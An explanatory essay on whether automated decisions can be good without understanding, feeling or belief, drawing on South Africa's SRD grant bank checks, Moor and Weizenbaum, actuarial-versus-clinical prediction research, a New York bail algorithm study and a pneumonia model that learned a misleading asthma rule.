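# Whether good automated decisions require understanding, feeling or belief

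## What it means to decide, and to decide well

An automated decision is one in which a computer system selects a course of action, whether or not a person confirms it. Public agencies and companies rely on such decisions for welfare benefits, bail, credit and medical treatment. Many complaints about them concern errors or bias, which better data and more testing might reduce. Another complaint is that a computer system cannot decide well, or at least not when something serious is at stake, because it understands nothing about the case, feels nothing for the person in it and has no beliefs about either. This complaint would remain even if the errors disappeared. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since the 1970s, often with different ideas of what a decision is and what makes one good.

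### A grant refused by software

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with too little to live on. About 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The High Court judge Twala (2025) described how the scheme works in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. People can apply only on an electronic platform. The South African Social Security Agency may then test their means with a declaration, a screening questionnaire, a search of government databases and a check with their bank. The income threshold is R624 a month. A refused claimant can appeal to a tribunal, but the rules bar any evidence that the agency did not have at the time of the application.

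Daily Maverick's opinion article *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a hypothetical claimant whose aunt dies. Friends and relatives pay money into the claimant's account for the funeral. After the funeral, the claimant applies for the grant because they have no job or steady income. The automated bank check finds the deposits and disqualifies them without anyone asking what the money was for.

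It is unclear whether this refusal was a mistake. The two organisations that brought the court case, a think tank and a campaign group, argued that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude funeral collections. The state counted any payment that reached the account in the month, and warned that excluding loans and gifts could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. Twala declared the bank verification unconstitutional in January 2025, but the government's appeal suspended his ruling (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment.

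The law sometimes defines an automated decision more narrowly than this report does above. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains the rule through a Dutch fine, now under appeal, for automatically suspending drivers with low ratings or suspected fraud. In a British trial, a model picks benefit claims for review and staff decide what happens to each claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The trial therefore seems to fall outside Article 22. The staff's role is a form of human oversight, meaning an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an automated decision. But the model still selects who has to go through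 a review, and the selection itself harms claimants whose reviews find no payment error. The Administrative Fairness Lab, which criticises the trial, reports that only 21% of the Department for Work and Pensions' reviews find one.

### Selecting and weighing

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card for a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out which courses of action are open, weighing them, and choosing on the basis of that weighing. A sceptic can grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, since even a coin toss produces a selection, while denying that they investigate or evaluate anything.

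Moor answered with the checkers program of A. L. Samuel, an early example of machine learning. Nobody could program checkers by brute force at the time. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which at three choices per billionth of a second would take 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, which in its simplest form is

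score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p measures some feature of the arrangement of pieces and each w is the weight that feature carries. The program played a great many games, some of them against itself, and adjusted the weights according to what had mattered for winning. It also tried out new features from a stockpile. It started as a poor player and went on to beat a champion. Moor did not think one such win established its competence. He did think the program plainly decided in the broad sense, because it had options, evaluated them and selected a move on the basis of the evaluation. The fact that the evaluation was a polynomial made no difference to him: a person could play by the same formula, only much more slowly, and would still be making decisions.

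The grant software is a much weaker candidate. It gathers information from banks and databases and then selects an outcome, with almost no weighing in between. If the deposits exceed the threshold, the claim fails. People did any weighing earlier, when they wrote the regulations and chose deposits as a proxy for means. In a similar example from Moor, a company spokesman announces that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Talk of "the computer's decision" can credit a machine with a competence it lacks, and in the grant case it also draws attention away from the people who chose the rule.

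Moor argued that deciding doesn't have to be conscious, because a lot of human deciding isn't. People choose food and clothes without knowing why, and a driver in heavy traffic makes complex decisions while thinking about something else. He concluded that awareness of one's own deciding can't be essential to deciding, since it ranges from full to none.

Moor's driving example counts against the claim that a decider must be aware of each decision, but less clearly against the claim that a decider must be a conscious being. The driver is awake, sees the road and could be asked about the lane change a minute later, so someone could say that her inattentive choices count as decisions only because a conscious person makes them. The example can't rule this out, because everyone in it is conscious. The case against requiring a conscious decider therefore depends on the checkers example, where only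 the structure of the process supports calling it a decision.

The last objection Moor considered was that people decide and merely use computers to do it. He thought this confused the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under a constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can likewise delegate power to a computer, and they give up some control when they do. The grant scheme shows that someone can also have the power without the ability. The members of the appeal tribunal can overturn a refusal, but they lack the ability to decide this kind of case well as long as the rules keep out new evidence, because they can't learn about the funeral. In court the state conceded that the appeal did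 not allow further evidence, and Twala wrote that it would have to become a complete rehearing.

### The states in dispute

If a caseworker opened the same file, several things might happen in her mind that do not happen in the software, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

The caseworker might understand the claim. Understanding means grasping how things depend on one another well enough to handle new cases and say what would change the answer. If she does understand it, she sees that the deposits came because of the funeral and will stop now that it is over, and that she would answer differently if an employer had sent the money. She could also deal sensibly with an unfamiliar case, such as a claimant who holds cash for a neighbour who has no bank account.

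She might believe that the money paid for a burial, which here means taking it to be true outright. A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. She could have a credence of 0.9 that the money paid for a burial and still treat the matter as open. Whether a computer system can believe anything depends partly on what belief is. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes two accounts. Dispositionalists hold that what a system believes is a matter of how it is disposed to act, while representationalists hold that it must have certain internal representations of what it believes. The grant software is disposed to treat the claimant as someone with means, so on a generous dispositional reading it "believes" that the claimant has them. But it stores a record of deposits, and the dispute is about whether those deposits amount to means.

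She might feel something. A feeling here is an emotion or bodily affect as it is experienced, such as a pang of pity on reading about the aunt. Feelings are one kind of phenomenally conscious state, and seeing the colour of the folder is another. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it.

A functional state is an internal state identified by its causes and effects, leaving open whether it is experienced. Suppose the caseworker feels uneasy when the bank figure conflicts with the claimant's declaration, and the unease makes her check again. A programmer could write a flag that goes up on the same conflict and sends the file for another check. The flag would share much of the unease's functional role. But a description of causes and effects doesn't establish whether a system with the flag up experiences anything, unless we also assume a theory of consciousness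 on which such a description is enough.

Finally, she might act for a reason, which means doing something because of a consideration that counts in its favour. Suppose a claimant's good salary counts in favour of refusing a claim. An official who refuses it because of the salary acts for that reason. An official who refuses it because refusing is quicker makes the decision the salary supports, but not because of the salary.

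### Good in what sense?

A decision can be good in three senses, and people arguing about automation tend to switch between them. It can have a good outcome, as when a grant reaches a person who needs it. It can be made for good reasons, meaning that the considerations that led to the choice support it. Or it can be made by a decider with the right standing, one that had the authority to decide and was fit to have it.

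The funeral refusal does badly on outcome, since the household may go without food, and on reasons, since a deposit alone doesn't show what someone has to live on. Until the High Court ruled, it did better on standing, because the regulations allowed the agency to use bank checks.

Other versions of the case show more ways a decision can be good in one sense and bad in another. If the same check refuses a man with an undeclared salary, the outcome is right and the agency's authority is unchanged. But the reason is still the figure alone, which happens to give the right result this time and could not have distinguished his case from hers. If a clerk with no authority over grants hears about the funeral and slips an approval into the system, the outcome and the clerk's reasons are good, but she had no standing to decide. A tribunal member with the proper authority might weigh all the evidence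 carefully and reason well, yet reach a bad outcome by refusing a deserving claimant because of a forged payslip.

Outcomes can also look different in total than they do for one person. The agency approved 8.3 million of the 14 million people who applied in March 2023. The National Treasury argued that no other method proves individual income as reliably as the bank check, and that without it money would go to people who don't need it. The challengers cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that the scheme falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million people. That estimate rests on out-of-date unemployment records in the government databases, so it is weak evidence about the bank check in particular, and it comes from one party's argument, not the court's findings. But even if the Treasury is right about the totals, the woman with the funeral money still gets nothing, and she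 could reasonably say that good results on average don't justify rejecting her.

Even scoring the outcomes requires agreement on what "income" means, which the parties dispute. Moor would say the standards here are fuzzier than they look. He calls standards clear when every decision can be scored as correct or incorrect, as with a bet on a horse race, and fuzzy when some decisions are hard to score.

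A decider can follow the stated rules alone, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. In legal cases, this is called formalism. The grant software is built to decide this way. It applied the rules correctly as the state reads them, so anyone who calls its reasons bad is criticising either the rules or the practice of applying such rules without exceptions.

### Bases no one should accept

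The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum didn't think a correct answer was enough. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the distinction his 1976 book drew between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation and can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. He held that computers should not make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. In the passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

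A mental-state requirement, as the term is used here, is the claim that some decisions cannot be good unless the decider understands, feels, believes or experiences something. Moor defended a performance view, in which we judge a decider's competence by its record and justifications, regardless of what goes on inside it.

Weizenbaum compared computers to people from outside a culture, whose grounds for deciding he thought were bound to be inappropriate to the context. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at deciding what to do about a bacterial infection even though it never has one. Moor allowed that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to decide, but he held that nothing in principle stops an informed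 outsider from being competent.

Moor's reply seems about right for the grant, as far as it goes, because the software is an *uninformed* outsider. If it could learn what the deposits were for, the worst of the problem might go away without anyone giving it feelings. Infections are an easy case for Moor, though, because what a physician needs to know about bacteria can be written down, and having been ill adds little to it. Weizenbaum's examples were judges and psychiatrists, and he would presumably say that some of what they know only comes from living among people. If so, being fully informed requires the human experience whose necessity is in dispute. Moor's reply shows only that being an outsider doesn't by itself prevent someone from getting all the relevant information, not that an outsider can get it.

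Moor complained that Weizenbaum never made clear whether by "bases" he meant the computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give, and argued that Weizenbaum's claim fails either way.

If bases are inner workings, Moor thought it mostly unhelpful to ask whether a computer's match a human's, because the answer depends on how they are described. Samuel's program looks ahead as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial. The important question is whether the workings reliably produce good performance. According to the University of St Andrews lecture slides *What computers shouldn't do*, Weizenbaum also worried that large AI programs are incomprehensible. The slides give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. This is a serious objection to some systems,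 but incomprehensibility can't be what is wrong with all of them. Anyone can understand how the grant software compares deposits with a threshold, yet that comparison is still a poor basis for refusing a bereaved woman a grant.

If bases are justifications, Moor's case is stronger. A computer might one day support a ruling with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. Moor claimed only that this was possible, which is enough to counter a claim about what is "always and necessarily" true.

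The basis of a decision can also be the consideration that actually moved the decider, a third reading that Moor leaves out. A judge who rules against a defendant out of dislike, and then writes a flawless opinion, has given an excellent justification that was not her basis. A computer could likewise produce justifications that played no part in its decisions. Moor counted the justifications a system offers as evidence of its competence, but they don't show that the system decided *because of* them, so they establish less than he seems to have thought. Weizenbaum would still need to show that a computer can never be moved by the right considerations, and the quoted passage asserts this without arguing for it.

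Part of the disagreement may be about whether computers have the standing to decide, rather than whether they are competent. Weizenbaum said that computers *ought not* to be given these tasks even where their answers are correct. Moor, who had already separated the ability to decide from the power to do so, could accept much of this and still maintain that the computer was competent.

### Success without understanding

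The philosopher Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, accepted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that people often can't tell from human writing, but he denied that they understand it. In his account, they process the formal structure of texts statistically, whereas people work with meaning. He argued that AI is new because it has separated the ability to act successfully from any need to be intelligent or to understand. A sea wave also affects the world without understanding anything, but these systems, unlike a wave, can learn to have different or better effects.

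Floridi drew part of his evidence from failures. He reported that a January 2023 version of ChatGPT fumbled a question about the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Mistakes like that belong to the models of the time, so the thesis can't depend on them. It holds that success is possible without understanding, so more success is no evidence against it, and it is hard to say what would be. If understanding is what the caseworker had, a grasp of dependencies that carries over to new cases, then one can test for it, and a system that passed enough tests would cast doubt on Floridi's denial that such systems understand. If understanding requires something more, such as contact with meaning that no performance could reveal, then tests can't count against the denial, but someone has to explain why a decision is worse without such understanding.

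Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, raises a similar doubt about the other half of the thesis, saying that whether solving problems is the same as intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Wong (2025) objects that writers on artificial agents, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act and don't ask how that is possible. Moor at least argued for a related claim, using the checkers program.

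It also matters which systems the thesis is about. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the criteria for an artificial agent that Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004: it interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control, and adapts by learning from past interactions. Samuel's program meets all three. The grant check meets the first two at best, since nothing in the regulations describes it learning from its refusals. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons. This seems to suit such a mixed collection of systems better. A high score on planning doesn't establish whether a system ever acts for a reason.

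Floridi has since suggested asking what kind of agents AI systems are instead of debating whether they "really" think, according to a lecture announcement, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. For decisions, that advice helps only up to a point. If the systems lack understanding, belief, feeling or experience, it still matters how much worse their decisions are as a result, and that could vary from greatly to not at all depending on which state is missing. We therefore need to ask what each state contributes to a decision and whether anything else could contribute the same. A caseworker's understanding would have distinguished the funeral money from wages. A question on the form and a right to send in the undertaker's invoice might have achieved the same result, though somebody would first have had to understand how families pay for funerals to include that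 question.

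## How far a track record can show that a decision maker is good

If a caseworker's understanding makes her decisions better, she should outperform a procedure that understands nothing. Researchers have tested this idea since the 1920s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas have usually done as well or better, which is the strongest evidence for the performance view.

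### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, traced these comparisons back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

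In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared "clinical" and "statistical" predictions. He called a prediction clinical if a person looked over the information and formed a judgement, and statistical if a formula or table combined the information the same way every time. The statistical method did at least as well in every study except one, and that one contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In one of the studies, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only a test score and high-school grades, while the counsellors also had more test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, but were worse at predicting men's.

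Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which the judges included doctors, social workers and parole boards. They counted one method as better only if it led by about the difference between getting 60% and 50% of cases right. The formulas did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. In most studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some kind of prediction at which clinicians excel, but the 8 studies had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference.

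Nearly half of these studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" overstates the result. Grove and Meehl suggested counting ties in favour of the formula because it generally costs less, but a lower cost doesn't show that it predicts better. Even a tie is a problem for the view that good decisions require mental states, because if a count of 21 facts does as well as a psychiatrist, it's hard to see what the psychiatrist's understanding adds to the prediction.

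### Why adding up a few numbers works

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) showed that even crude formulas do well. A linear model is a weighted sum, like the one Samuel's checkers program used. A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an *improper* one sets them another way, such as making them all equal.

Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding up the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, which is useless because the grades barely count. Each number first has to be standardised:

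standardised value = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the applicants are spread around the average. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Applicant | Test score | Standardised | Grade average | Standardised | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 750 | 1.33 | 3.3 | −0.80 | 0.53 |
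| Second | 680 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The second applicant comes out ahead. If the test counted double, the first applicant would win by 1.87 to 1.60, so the weights can matter a great deal when two people are close together. Across a large group they matter much less. For example, if X and Y are unrelated measures with the same spread, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation is even higher if X and Y are positively related.

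Dawes compared several ways of making the same predictions. These are the average correlations with the actual outcomes in four of his examples:

| What they predicted | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
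| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In a "model of the judge", researchers fit a formula to a judge's own ratings and then use the formula instead of the judge. The formula predicts real outcomes better than the judge does, even though researchers fit it without any data on those outcomes.

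The usual explanation is consistency. Suppose a judge's rating is the sum of a steady policy and some noise, such as tiredness or the effect of having just read a brilliant application. If the noise has nothing to do with either the policy or the outcome, then

correlation of rating with outcome = correlation of policy with outcome × (spread of policy ÷ spread of rating)

If the noise varies as much as the policy does, the last term is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A policy that correlates with the outcome at 0.50 then produces ratings that correlate at only 0.35. The formula applies the policy without the noise, so its ratings correlate at 0.50. This gain depends on the policy correlating positively with the outcome. A formula that ranked applicants with *low* grades higher would be perfectly consistent but would still select badly.

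Dawes and his colleague Corrigan picked the weights at random, keeping only the direction of each factor, and on average these models did about as well as the models of the judges. This suggests that the judges' policies contained little special insight about how much each factor matters. The people had contributed the choice of factors and the knowledge of each one's direction. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, doctors rated various features of each patient's biopsy and then the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived. A formula that combined their ratings of the features did, but it relied on the doctors to read the biopsies.

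So these results are evidence against requiring understanding in whatever *combines* the information. They don't show that understanding is unnecessary altogether, because experts had already chosen which information to use. The formulas' simplicity does help the performance view, because nobody thinks that adding two numbers involves understanding, whereas a language model that performs well might understand something.

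A decision maker can have a better record than the experts and still have a poor one. The equal-weight score at Oregon correlated with later ratings at 0.48, so it accounted for only about 23% of their variation. One dean dismissed earlier correlations of 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for the committee by saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that predicting 16% of the variation is better than predicting 4%, and that there was no reason to assume anyone could predict the rest. He seems right about which method to use, but the dean also had a point, because someone rejected by either method could reasonably ask why the department was so confident.

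Some formulas predict only about as well as people do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, so complexity evidently doesn't guarantee a better record. But the study gives little support to the view that prediction requires understanding, since the people didn't beat the tool either.

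### Bail decisions in New York

The older studies mostly involved small groups and modest stakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) covers 758,027 defendants for whom New York City judges had to decide on release between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date, so the decision was supposed to rest on a prediction.

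The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees, an algorithm that builds many small branching rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including past failures to appear, but not race. They tested it on 110,938 cases held out of the training data.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known about it and thought jail was worse. To find out which, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. If judges agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk to accept, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge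 releases.

Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of all defendants and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3%, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.0%.

The researchers also simulated replacing the judges' ranking. Failures to appear would drop by about 25% if the number of people in jail stayed the same, or the number in jail would drop by about 42% if the rate of failures to appear stayed the same. They call these failures "crime" for convenience, which makes the first result easy to misread. They found similar but smaller gains in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 urban counties, where they also counted new arrests. They did not propose letting the algorithm decide, and said courts would surely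 use it as an aid.

They also used the old method of training an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and it did much better than the judges. The judges could see a defendant's manner and clothes, which the algorithm couldn't, but this seems to have made their decisions worse rather than better.

### Outcomes nobody observed

Any record like this is seriously limited because earlier human decisions determined whose outcomes we see. A judge, for example, learns whether a defendant comes back to court only if she releases him. The people whose outcomes we know are therefore not a random sample, a difficulty named in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

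Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records. She releases the 60 who have family in the courtroom, and 6 of them miss their court date. She jails the other 40, of whom 20 would have missed theirs. The data don't record family attendance, so an algorithm trained on the released defendants predicts that people with this record fail to appear 10% of the time. If it releases all 100, 26 of them will fail to appear. The judge had useful information, but her caution looks like a mistake when judged by the data.

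We know how released defendants behaved, so we have to guess only when an algorithm would release someone the judge jailed. The comparison between strict and lenient judges involves only jailing additional people, so it avoids the guess. For the simulated reductions of 25% and 42%, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They found broadly similar results under much more pessimistic assumptions, but the comparison between judges is still better evidence that judges misrank defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later built algorithms for New York bail that correct for the missing outcomes. These made more accurate predictions, so the missing outcomes had been affecting real predictions, and researchers can partly correct for them.

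Kleinberg and colleagues complain that the earlier psychologists mostly ignored this problem, and the Oregon study shows why it matters. It compared the admissions committee's ratings with later success only for students the committee had admitted. The study couldn't detect any skill the committee had at spotting hopeless applicants, because those applicants never became students. The committee's 0.19 also rests on only 23 students. The formula's figure comes from admitted students too, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would disappear with complete data. The Illinois comparison seems safer, because the people making the predictions had not chosen who got in.

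Decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Dawes mentions a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, gives it less attention and gets a small tip. An admissions officer may likewise take credit for a student whom the programme taught well. The same thing happens with statistical models. One linked asthma to better outcomes in pneumonia patients because doctors had treated those with asthma so intensively.

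### Clear and fuzzy standards

Bail has what Moor called a clear standard, because a missed court date is easy to recognise. He thought a track record matters most when the standard is clear, as it is in betting on horses. If we can see how often a bettor wins, it hardly matters whether he can explain his picks. Moor added that explanations become important again when the record is missing or we don't trust it. They are important for bail because much of the record doesn't exist.

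His example of a fuzzy standard is a professor grading students. There may be no way to count how many grades are correct, but we can ask the professor to justify them. Suppose he gave an essay a B because its main argument assumes what it sets out to prove. We can read the essay and check whether it does, and whether he marked down other essays for the same fault. Most of our evidence about the professor has to come from his reasons, because no later event settles whether the grade was right in the way that the result of a horse race settles whether a bet was good.

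MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, recommended drugs for bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria. It applied more than 200 if-then rules to test results, allergies and other details that doctors entered. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the experts sometimes disagreed with one another about the right therapy. MYCIN was doing as well as an expert if they would have accepted each other's recommendations 75% of the time, but much worse if they would have accepted 95%.

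MYCIN could also explain why it requested information and how it had reached a conclusion. These explanations came from the rules that had produced the recommendation, so they were better evidence of how the decision was made than a flawless opinion from a judge who had really ruled out of dislike. But a doctor would still have to assess whether the rules were correct, because the explanations couldn't show that.

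Sometimes the reasons for a formula are good enough to justify using it without a track record. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping someone from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. According to Dawes, the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was both better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the old one, and the city adopted it. People could see why this was an improvement without a history of successful bullet choices.

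Relying on reasons has a drawback, however, because an articulate professor can find something to say for almost any grade, and so can a computer program that writes well. A bettor's explanations don't change whether he picked a winner. The decisions for which we most need justifications are therefore also ones where a bad decision maker can most easily pass off poor justifications as good.

### Where a record stops being evidence

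A track record can be accurate and complete but measure the wrong outcome. Dawes admitted that the studies he reviewed predicted short-term results such as first-year grades, while a graduate school presumably wants people who will do well over a whole career. Critics suggested that experts might be better at predicting what really matters. Dawes replied that the critics had had 25 years to produce an example and hadn't, and that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. His reply is good if the real aim is a later version of the same outcome, but weaker if the aim is something the formula doesn't measure. Kleinberg and colleagues made this point about sentencing, which closely resembles bail. A judge passing sentence may care about deterrence, retribution and remorse, so even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better than she does, that isn't evidence that it would choose better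 sentences. They chose to study bail partly because its legal aim is so narrow.

A track record is also weak evidence about cases that are rare in it. A system that fails disastrously in one case in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The biographical article *Paul E. Meehl* recounts Meehl's well-known example of an exceptional case. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but a clinician knows he has just broken his leg and should obviously overrule the formula. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely know anything so decisive and so shouldn't overrule formulas often. The studies support him, since clinicians with extra information still usually failed to beat the formula.

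But people do sometimes know about a broken leg. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, noted that AI had by then matched experts on various predictive tasks, but that experts could still use contextual information the AI's predictions left out. The funeral money in the South African grant case is close to a broken leg too. An official can check an undertaker's invoice, and it bears directly on whether the claimant has a regular income. Meehl's evidence gives a reason to distrust exceptions based on a feeling that a claimant seems deserving, but not to ignore the invoice.

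Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", even though no clinician was known to do better overall. Abandoning the formula was probably a mistake, since clinicians make errors too and theirs may be less obvious. But if the staff could reliably recognise some of the formula's errors, they could have corrected those and kept the formula for everything else. They couldn't learn whether this was possible from an overall accuracy figure. They would have to look at the individual mistakes and find out what the staff knew at the time.

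Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Processing another million grant applications would not settle which meaning of "income" to use when judging whether the South African agency's refusals were correct.

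## What understanding contributes to a decision

Formulas often predict as well as experts do, so understanding may add little to a prediction about a familiar kind of case. But many decisions need more than such a prediction. The case may be unlike any earlier one, the decision may itself change what happens next, or the decider may not know enough to decide well and need to recognise this.

Philosophers largely agree that understanding consists in grasping how things connect, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025). Understanding should therefore help in all three situations.

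Understanding a rule's purpose can help someone apply it to an unfamiliar case. Suppose a caseworker for the South African grant sees a large deposit from a savings club whose members take turns receiving the pot. The regulations don't mention savings clubs, but if she understands why income matters for the grant, she can see that the deposit is mostly the claimant's own savings.

Suppose the agency plans to announce that deposits above R624 will lead to refusal. She would expect claimants to start asking their relatives for cash, after which bank records would reveal even less about who has money. She would be predicting the effect of an intervention, and a formula fitted to older bank records would have no data on that effect, because nobody had a reason to avoid the bank when those records were made.

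She might also realise that she can't tell whether a claimant could draw on a foreign trust fund, and pass the file to a lawyer. Noticing that a case is beyond her competence is useful even if she can't resolve it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a caseworker might handle odd deposits well but be badly overconfident about trusts.

### The asthma rule

A research project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who aren't very ill. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.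 AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They were also testing a less accurate program that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. They asked the doctors about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

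Some invented numbers show how the rule could be accurate and still lead to a harmful decision. Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients:

| | Patients | Past care | Deaths | Risk the model learns | Risk if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | Intensive | 50 | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | Ordinary ward | 990 | 11% | 15% |

The model's figures are exactly right for these patients. They would also be accurate on a test set from the same hospital, because the asthma patients in it would have received intensive care too. The hospital then adopts the model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. That includes all the asthma patients, and 250 of the next 1,000 asthma patients die instead of 50.

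The error comes from using the answer to one question for another. The model estimates how often asthma patients died under the care they used to get:

past risk = (share in intensive care × risk there) + (share at home × risk at home)

With everyone in intensive care, this comes to (1 × 5%) + (0 × 25%) = 5%. The admission decision depends on the 25%, but the formula multiplies it by zero, so the data contain no information about it. A larger dataset from the same hospital wouldn't help. The data would be more useful if some asthma patients had stayed at home and the records identified them, but doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases, so the estimate of the 25% would still be too low.

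Nobody checked whether the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers assumed they had, and knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data. With the invented numbers, a model that didn't know who had asthma would give everyone a risk of 10.4%. The asthma patients would then stay in hospital, although the model would still greatly underestimate their risk at home. The dataset also recorded wheezing, so a model might have relearned some of the pattern from that. The researchers worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that no one had spotted. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively.

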